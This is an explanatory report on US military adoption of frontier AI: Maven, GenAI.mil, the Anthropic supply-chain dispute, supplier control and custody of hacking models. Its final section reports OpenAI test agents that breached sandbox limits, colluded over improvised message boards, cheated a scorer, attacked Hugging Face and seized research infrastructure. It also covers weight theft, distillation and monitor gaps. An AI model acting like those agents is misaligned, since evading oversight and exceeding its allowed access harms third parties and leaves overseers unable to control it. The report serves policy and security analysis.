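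Feinberg's memo moved oversight of the system from NGA to the central AI office and made the Army responsible for the contracts. It also ended NGA's role as the system's *authorising official*, who accepts the risk of running a system on a network. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that this role went to the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary who also supervises the central AI office. One part of the department now runs Maven, promotes it and decides whether it is secure enough. Feinberg expected the new status to bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. A former senior defence official suspected that the rush had left security flaws, but gave no examples.

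It is unclear whether the department finished the nearly two dozen tasks in the memo on time. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that the department had recently appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury as the system's programme director. By late November she had left that job, according to an unnamed source in Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Department spokespeople would not say who was running the programme.

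The central AI office became the Super Intelligence Office that month. In September, President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The office's programmes and contracts continued as before, according to ExecutiveGov, although it removed details of its leadership from its website. Cameron Stanley, who has headed the office since January 2026, previously led Project Maven and worked at Amazon Web Services.

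Under Stanley, Maven is spreading beyond targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported Stanley's claim that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. He also sees uses for it in logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A budget analyst with a Maven account need not have access to the targeting tools, but someone has to set and check those permissions.

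The models inside Maven have changed too. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude became the language model in the Maven Smart System. Language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns in thousands of labelled images. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August 2026 the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven. A model that can hack could reach the commands the same way, as a new component in software they already use.

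### GenAI.mil

The Air Force and the Army had tried smaller chatbots, but GenAI.mil was for general use from the start. It launched with a version of Google's Gemini, and Defense Secretary Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and use it immediately, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported 1.1 million users early in 2026, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million in June.

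The department had already given the figure of 1.7 million in early July, before it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government on 31 August. The new models may explain the higher figure Graham reported in September, or officials may have changed how they count.

Early users told reporters that the platform was good for memos and slides, though some doubted that it could do much more. But the department told Congress that nine writers from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Users have also built more than 100,000 custom AI agents on the platform, but that number doesn't measure how much the agents can do without supervision.

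All three chatbots are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's security standard for sensitive but unclassified information. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) reports that officials do not intend to use them for combat and that the department is developing separate AI for classified networks. The limit to unclassified information may change, since Stanley said in the summer that he was looking at higher classification levels for GenAI.mil. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) states that models from several companies were already running on the platform at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified work. This claim conflicts with the later Military Times account and probably refers to the department's separate agreements for classified networks.

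It is hard to establish whether the military versions keep the safeguards of the commercial ones. Military Times paraphrased OpenAI's head of government sales as saying that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil was meant to make unclassified work more efficient "while maintaining safeguards". The department had demanded the right to use any AI it buys for all "lawful purposes". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it dropped plans to add Claude after Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract about permitted uses does not determine what a model refuses to do, and neither OpenAI's statement nor the department's demand shows whether ChatGPT Mil refuses the same hacking requests as the public version.

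### What review fits into four days?

In August an unnamed official told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the department had recently integrated a version of a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. By contrast, Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil only after months of security testing. A former defence official said that the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency take part in such tests.

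Four days is plausible if the department treats a new Gemini model as an update to a service it has already approved. Reviewers would then check only what had changed. They could confirm that data stays inside the government's environment, run a set of automated tests, and perhaps run a ready-made hacking simulation like AISI's. They would struggle to investigate a surprising result or to spend long enough looking for prompts that get past the model's refusals. AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview showed that updates deserve this attention.

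The four days also began at commercial release, so the department may have had the model before then, perhaps through the voluntary early-access framework. The official named neither the model nor the network, and "integrated" could mean anything from a test by a few engineers to availability for everyone. Officials were responding to criticism that the Pentagon was too slow, so they had good reason to pick their fastest example. The claim is good evidence that the department can install a model quickly, but almost no evidence of how well anyone checked it.

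### What pushes a capability outward

Permanent funding gives a system people whose job is to expand it. For fiscal 2027 the department asked for $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related system for coordinating strikes. It also wants Maven at the centre of a larger plan to connect every sensor, weapon and commander. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the main platform for command, the department would be tied to it for a decade. Palantir has an obvious interest in that outcome. The companies on GenAI.mil have a similar but weaker one, since the platform offers them the department's whole workforce as potential users.

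User demand has been at least as important for Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Commanders who hear that result will want the system, even though an exercise is an easier test than combat because targeting errors don't kill anyone.

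Military leaders can order units to adopt an AI tool that the units did not ask for. In January 2026 the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory platform for generative AI at Impact Level 5 and gave its organisations until 30 April to switch. ExecutiveGov reported that the Air Force and Space Force retired their older AI tools in favour of it. After such an order, a cautious unit cannot keep using a tool it knows, and an update to the shared platform reaches all of its users.

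A hacking model would spread for somewhat different reasons. Few of GenAI.mil's users would ask for one, since supply clerks, for example, have no use for exploits. The pressure would probably come first from the people who defend the networks on every base, who could make a good case for a model that finds flaws.

### What holds it back

Before a system can run on a military network, an authorising official must grant an *authority to operate*, a formal approval based on a security review. Approval can take up to 18 months, and Stanley has put the process under review. The department is also testing AI agents that do some of the paperwork, according to Edwards. Faster paperwork need not weaken security, but the long wait has given reviewers time to find problems.

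Classified networks slow the spread of AI further. Michael said he could not simply "turn on a few other models" when the department fell out with Anthropic, because connecting a model to those networks takes a lot of work. For a while, this difficulty restricted use of the models even without a written rule. It will matter less as more suppliers connect their models.

Some organisations also keep a register of how they use AI. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the Air Force's equipment, plans to enter all of its AI uses in the Air Force's register, CLARA. In the first phase of its plan, which it expects to take about six months, the command will list its data, AI uses and staff skills. It will then set up an office and a governing board, train staff, and promote approved tools. It must meet the criteria for each phase before starting the next. If a model later turns out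 to be dangerous, the command could use the register to find out who depends on it.

However, a register of uses does not track what a model can do. An entry for "summarising maintenance reports" stays accurate after an update that makes the model much better at hacking. The other barriers have a similar gap, because an authorising official mainly considers the security of the system and its data, and classification limits who can see secrets. Unless the NSA's tests for GenAI.mil also measure hacking ability, a model could pass all of these barriers without anyone asking whether it should be in general use.

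### A new command for unmanned systems

A government can also create a headquarters for a technology. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. He said it would have "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. These would give it some control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each service would set up its own headquarters to support it, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

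A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West, on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, leads it and reports directly to Hegseth. A memo of 30 November set the team's timetable, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported:

- by 31 December 2026, consult Congress about the command's proposed powers over purchasing and its service-like authorities;
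- by 7 January 2027, send Trump the department's choice of commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operation.

Congress has to pass a law to create the command in full. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command in its defence bill for fiscal 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported discouraging signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. The start-up money depends on a separate budget bill whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). The November memo allows for the possibility that Congress won't act by stating that the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth might therefore be able to set up much of the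 organisation without a new law, but only with powers he already has.

Special Operations Command is the closest model for the new autonomous warfare command. Congress created it in a 1986 law, after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and poor coordination during the invasion of Grenada. It prepares special forces for operations and has its own budget to buy equipment that only they need. For example, the Army can buy a standard helicopter, and the command pays for the changes its pilots require. An assistant secretary of defense oversees the command's organisation and budget, much as a civilian secretary does for a service. Nobody has yet said who would oversee the new command in this way. Punaro (2026), in *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command*, argues that the underlying question is much the same now that another capability has become central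 to how America fights.

Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, says in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* that the new command proposed by the Senate would repeat work done elsewhere. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, expects it to try to expand its mission, as other commands do. Supporters could reply that the services' own drone programmes are scattered and slow, which is why the Senate committee wanted one headquarters to set common standards.

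### Would the new command control frontier models?

The command's approved mission concerns unmanned systems, and its authority over frontier AI models is not settled. According to the November memo, the command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building and sustaining large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities". That wording covers a drone and presumably the software that flies it, but it does not obviously cover a model that finds flaws in networks.

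The strongest evidence for a wider role comes from coverage of Hegseth's speech. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, summarising Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that the command's portfolio would include AI and command and control systems as well as drones. Maven is an AI-based command and control system, so the new command could claim it. But Feinberg's March memo suggested permanently placing Maven in a possible new office for linking sensors, weapons and commanders. Nobody has reported a plan to transfer Maven, GenAI.mil or the NSA's hacking models to the new command.

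Special Operations Command is a precedent of limited use here because its buying power depends on a distinction between equipment that only special forces need and equipment that everyone uses. A helicopter modified for night raids is clearly the first kind, but the same frontier model could plan a drone swarm's route, draft a budget and look for flaws in an enemy's network. The new command, the central AI office and Cyber Command could each claim the model, and under the present rules the Secretary of Defense would have to choose among them.

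## How much control does the company that built the model keep?

Any command or office that obtains a frontier model will probably be using a commercial product. If the command connects to the company's servers, the company can watch requests, tighten the filters and cut off access. If the command has a copy on a classified network, the company loses nearly all of that control. But the company's training still shapes how the model behaves, and the company can refuse to supply the next version.

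The best evidence comes from the lawsuit Anthropic filed after the Defense Department formally declared it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's main model, reaches military users, and the government did not dispute most of that description.

### What survives on a classified network

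Since March 2025 the department has used a version called Claude Gov, which it gets through other companies' platforms. Once Anthropic has delivered the model to the department or a main contractor, Anthropic cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The delivered model does not change by itself, so any change requires Anthropic to train a replacement, which the department and cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations.

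The company mostly loses its power to choose who gets access once it delivers the model, because it cannot take back a copy on a network it cannot reach. It can still withhold the next model. That is a bigger threat to a hacking unit than to an office that drafts memos, because a model used for hacking can become outdated within months.

Contract limits stay legally binding on a classified network, but Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them. Its terms for the department always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If an analyst broke the ban, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak or from the department itself. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, so the dispute between Anthropic and the department was not about using Claude for hacking.

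Refusals are most likely to last when the company has trained them into the model's weights. The commercial Claude also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An agency that wants fewer refusals may therefore need the company's help, unless it has the weights, the right to retrain them and people who know how.

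Engineers from the company can keep working inside a closed network if the agency lets them. Anthropic reportedly placed about six at the NSA, and they would presumably see more of how the agency uses Mythos than the company sees of how Claude Gov is used. But they could not lawfully report secret operations to colleagues without clearances, and the agency could send them home. Their main leverage would be the agency's reliance on them to adapt each new model.

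### The demand for all lawful uses

Relations between Anthropic and the Defense Department were good until late 2025. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its central AI office signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

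Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

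The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In court the government conceded that no statute supported this wider ban. The Justice Department also said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Defense Department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

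Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo that justified them, in which he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that an elected government should decide how the military lawfully uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the supplier of a critical system keeping control over lawful military uses.

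Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025 lends some support to this argument. He says Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. No commander could accept that during an attack. The best reply is that the department could buy a different model. Anthropic stated its limits openly and offered to help the department switch. Declining to sell a product for two purposes is also very different from commanding an operation. This reply is weaker when no other supplier has an equally good model, or when a command has already built its work around Claude.

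Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, with Amodei saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The department can answer that it tests weapons and is accountable for them, so it should judge when a system is ready. Anthropic probably knows more than the department about how its model fails, but that would justify a limit that ends once the model passes agreed tests, rather than a permanent ban.

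Anthropic argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold thousands of separate records about someone, which a model could quickly combine into a detailed account of that person's life. Claude might also collect more about Americans than its user intended. Congress is the obvious body to close these gaps in the law, since nobody elected Anthropic. Until it does, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves them open, and the government's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful.

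### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on most of its claims. One designation relied on a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She held that an open disagreement over contract terms did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence for the later claim. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

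On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

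The supporting evidence was rather thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusals at one agency and on a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Lin's order also records as undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei told the department he had no objection to the use an executive had questioned. But the appeals court asked only whether the Secretary's judgment was reasonable, and it deferred to him on national security. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

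Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the department can still exclude Anthropic's products under the second. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

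The Washington ruling could affect every supplier. Trained refusals are the form of control most likely to keep working on a classified network, and the court has accepted them as a possible reason to exclude a company that means no harm. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A supplier may therefore hesitate to train a military model to refuse anything lawful.

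### The NSA kept its access

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, yet it used Mythos while the department was telling courts that Anthropic was a security risk. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it distrusted so much. The agency probably did so partly because it had few other leading models to choose from that spring.

Axios found the administration divided. Some defence officials thought the dispute proved that Anthropic might not be available when the military needed it, while others just wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost, quotes Michael telling CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". It also quotes his interview of 20 November, in which he said the department was not using Claude for war activities, its supply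 chain or the things Anthropic refused to do, but that leaves open whether the NSA still had Mythos.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

The court record contains far less about other suppliers' terms. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth's January order applied to any contract for AI services, so OpenAI and Google presumably had to accept the same wording to supply the department. Google's Gemini was on GenAI.mil by then, and OpenAI announced an agreement around the time the department broke with Anthropic.

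OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was describing a rival's deal on the day he lost his own, so his opinion is weak evidence about how the layer works. The layer's value would depend on who runs it. OpenAI could enforce a filter on its own servers, but on a classified network the department might control both the filter and the model. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

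### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used its control over access most freely before the government had an agreed procedure for new models. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The project began with about 40 organisations, of which Anthropic named only 12, and later grew to about 150. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company, but Anthropic decided which organisations got access.

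The decision about who got access had public consequences. Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Everyone who uses the affected software benefits once its makers fix the flaws. Until then, only organisations on the access list could use Mythos to search their own systems, even though others had the same flaws. The NSA was reportedly on the list from the start, while CISA had to wait.

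Anthropic had good reason to hold the model back, since an open release would have helped attackers as well as defenders. But a company is badly placed to judge which hospital, ministry or power grid most needs protecting, and nobody outside it had to approve the choice. The arrangement was also fragile for the government, because the military red teams testing classified networks reportedly had Mythos only through Glasswing, a private access programme.

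### Safety updates and recalls

Memorandum 11, which Trump signed in June, is meant to limit this kind of dependence. The Next Web reports that commercial vendors must get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The rule matters most for models that run on a company's own servers, because Anthropic already lacks the technical means to change Claude Gov after delivery.

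Requiring a supplier to get permission before installing an update has a clear safety benefit, because it gives the government a chance to test the new version before operators get it.

Urgent repairs are harder. Suppose a supplier discovers that a certain prompt makes its model attack computers outside its target list. It could add a filter for ordinary customers within hours, but for a military customer that filter is a modification, and it may count as degrading the system if it also blocks legitimate attacks. The supplier would have to ask the military first, and the dangerous version would stay in use until the military answered. A recall would raise the same problem, with more at stake if a unit were using the model in an operation.

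The government and the supplier could agree in advance which emergency fixes need no further approval, and name an officer who can decide on the rest at any hour. Under Memorandum 12, the NSA's director may already be able to order an agency to disconnect a dangerous system, but he would need the supplier to tell him about the flaw. A useful contract would therefore require prompt warnings about flaws as well as forbid unapproved changes. The ban on unapproved changes protects the military only from its suppliers, so it would not have stopped the White House from limiting the NSA's access in June.

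### Could the government do without the supplier?

The least drastic option is to make models easy to replace. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design for this. By *decision sovereignty* they mean that the state keeps control of six things:

- which model outputs may inform which actions;
- which model handles a task;
- when to change or restore a version;
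- what the system refuses and when it calls in a superior;
- the records;
- final approval.

The paper identifies five ways a supplier can gain influence without giving orders. The supplier can build restrictions into the model or its terms, change versions, threaten to withdraw, or withhold information that the user needs to understand a refusal. The fifth is that military staff may gradually adjust their habits to suit the product. To counter this influence, the government would own a layer of software between the models and the people who act on their output. That layer would select the model, apply the government's limits, keep the logs and send serious decisions to a human. Officials could then test whether a mission would continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

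Wei and Shu report no experiments and withhold their system's internal methods, so nobody can check how well it would work. Their design also suits an analyst's assistant better than a hacking agent, because it treats the model's output as advice that a person reviews before anyone acts. A hacking agent may send hundreds of commands to a target in one session.

The department's break with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how quickly a military can replace a supplier. On 11 September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A headquarters could cope with such a delay if the old model kept running, but not if the supplier could switch it off. Replacing a supplier also doesn't help much if every leading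 model refuses similar requests.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see how the military uses it. The government can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests. But the government has to find and fix faults itself, and open models have trailed the leading closed ones at hacking. A unit might sensibly keep an open model in reserve while renting a better one, provided it secures the version it has retrained to attack.

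The government would have the most control over a model it built itself, because it could decide what the model learns, what it refuses and where it runs. But it would need enough chips, data and skilled researchers to match the leading companies, and it would have to keep spending as their models improved. A cheaper compromise would copy the nuclear weapons complex, in which contractors did much of the work but the government owned the result. A company could train a military version of its model under a contract that gives the government the weights and the right to alter them. The government would still depend on the company's skill for the next version, but it could keep using the current one without permission.

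## How is a dangerous model kept secure once a military has it?

Once a military has a copy of a model on its own network, the supplier can do little to protect it, so whoever has custody must do so. Someone could steal the weights, an authorized user could misuse the model, or the model itself could act beyond its orders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's own safety work in much the same way. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent the others. Encrypting the weights, for example, does not stop an analyst who has already logged in from misusing the model.

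Armed forces rarely describe how they guard a model. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI, which all reported in summer 2026 that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. The tests resembled the work of a guarded military unit because specialists were running hacking models with the usual safeguards deliberately reduced.

### Theft

The most familiar protection is to keep the model on a network with no connection to the internet. A thief then has to get into the building, recruit somebody who works there, or tamper with something the staff bring in. But no useful network is completely sealed, because new models, software updates and results have to be moved on or off it. Insiders also already have access, which is how the CIA lost the hacking tools that WikiLeaks published as Vault 7.

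Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point a dishonest administrator could copy them from the machine's memory. Some newer processors reduce this risk through *confidential computing*, which decrypts data only inside a protected part of the chip. A separate server releases the key only after the machine proves that it is running approved software. A thief then needs a flaw in the chip or control of the key server, rather than just one administrator's password.

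The size of a model's file also makes it harder to steal. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the site's outgoing connection carries at most 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 100 days to send the file out, which gives the guards time to notice. This limit does not prevent distillation, in which a copyist trains another model on the first model's answers, because the answers take up little space. To detect distillation, the custodian would have to watch for unusual numbers or patterns of questions. Distillation is mostly a problem for models on company servers, since outsiders cannot question a model on a closed network.

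Officials can also screen the people who run the machines, much as they screen nuclear crews, and can require two people to approve any copying of the weights. Software can enforce the two-person rule by splitting the key so that neither person's part works alone.

How much of this a site needs depends on who is trying to get in. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a site could probably keep out:

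- Level 1: an amateur;
- Level 2: a professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt;
- Level 3: a criminal syndicate or an insider;
- Level 4: a leading state's hackers in a routine operation;
- Level 5: the most capable states in an operation to which they give top priority.

RAND wrote mainly for AI companies and urged them to keep the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, let fewer people access them, and adopt confidential computing. A military's hacking model would presumably attract the attackers in levels 4 and 5, and a classified network does not automatically keep them out.

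The public text of Memorandum 11 sets no such levels. Instead, the White House gave officials until 3 September 2026 to plan computing centres with "appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI. By 3 October the intelligence and defence chiefs were to write baseline security practices for AI across the national security agencies. They also had to offer willing companies help with vetting staff, testing defences and protecting data centres. Government Executive (2026) describes the aim as stopping anyone from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models. The White House reviews the baseline before publication, and a classified annex may already contain stricter rules.

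The government also expects companies to be careful with their own models. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in June that companies releasing what he called "cyber weapons" had to be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). This matters to a military because a thief who cannot get into a classified network may find the same weights, or nearly the same, on the company's machines.

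### Misuse by someone with access

An authorised user might attack a target that nobody approved, pass the results to someone else, or be careless. Tiered access limits the damage by giving each group only what its job requires, so only a small team of operators has a version of the model that writes exploits.

The custodian then has to check that every route to the model has the right filters. Anthropic overlooked one such route. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, a channel for contractors lacked the filters that block help with biological weapons. A military that offers one model through several programs and networks could easily make the same mistake.

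Filters that block hacking would stop a military hacking unit from doing its job. The unit can instead restrict targets by letting the model connect only to addresses on an approved list. It can also log every request under a named account and store the logs where the user cannot edit them. With thousands of requests a day to review, the unit will probably have another AI model read the logs first.

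### Action beyond the model's orders

An agent can go wrong even when its user is honest and its task is lawful. The custodian can restrict its access by giving it *limited credentials*, which are passwords or digital keys that open only the machines it needs and expire when the task ends. The custodian can also cap the computing power it uses and keep it away from payment accounts. In one of the Anthropic tests described below, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number but failed to get any.

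A time limit ends an agent's run whether or not it has finished the task. Some evidence supports using one, since OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and communicate without permission.

If those limits fail, somebody has to stop the agent. Memorandum 11 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this to mean that a system is tested, monitored while it runs, and "severable", presumably so that someone can cut it off. A *shutdown* stops the running copies, while a *recall* also withdraws the stored weights from everyone who has them. The memorandum's public text also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, so the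 emergency rules may be in the annex.

### What is known about military practice

The public record confirms some of these safeguards in military or intelligence use, mostly the older ones.

| Safeguard | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Closed classified networks | Documented; the Defense Department runs commercial models on them |
| Cleared staff | Documented at the NSA |
| Tiered access | Reported at the NSA, with unclear terms |
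| Withdrawal of access | Reported; some NSA users lost Mythos 5 in June |
| Automatic monitoring | Documented for Claude Gov, but the monitor cannot block anything |
| Logs of users | Reported for the government's review of new models; unknown for operations |
| Human supervision of agents | Cyber Command says it requires this, but has not described the details |
| Encrypted weights on protected hardware | RAND recommends it; military use unknown |
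| Two-person approval for copying weights | Similar to the nuclear rule; military use for AI models unknown |
| Expiring credentials, spending limits and time limits | Sensible practice; military use for hacking models unknown |
| Recall of every copy | No public military example |

"Unknown" could mean that an agency has classified the details or that the safeguard doesn't exist. Outsiders cannot tell which.

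### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and from other agents, but all the agents installed software through the same internal service.

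About 1,200 agents turned that service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

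The exercises were part of the cause. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found their answers by cheating, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

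Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common, or more serious, during a training run that helped produce the research model. Some agents refused to join the attack and wrote that it was unethical. Others noticed that it was outside their task and carried on.

Staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the shared service offline, the security team found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. The team removed the credentials,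 closed the routes it knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. On 19 July, agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, partly with keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

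OpenAI then had to recall the research model. It reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July. It moved the affected versions to restricted storage, deleted the copies left elsewhere, and started changing their encryption keys. OpenAI is a single company and controlled all the machines involved. A military with copies at several bases, some of them run by contractors, would have a harder time finding every copy.

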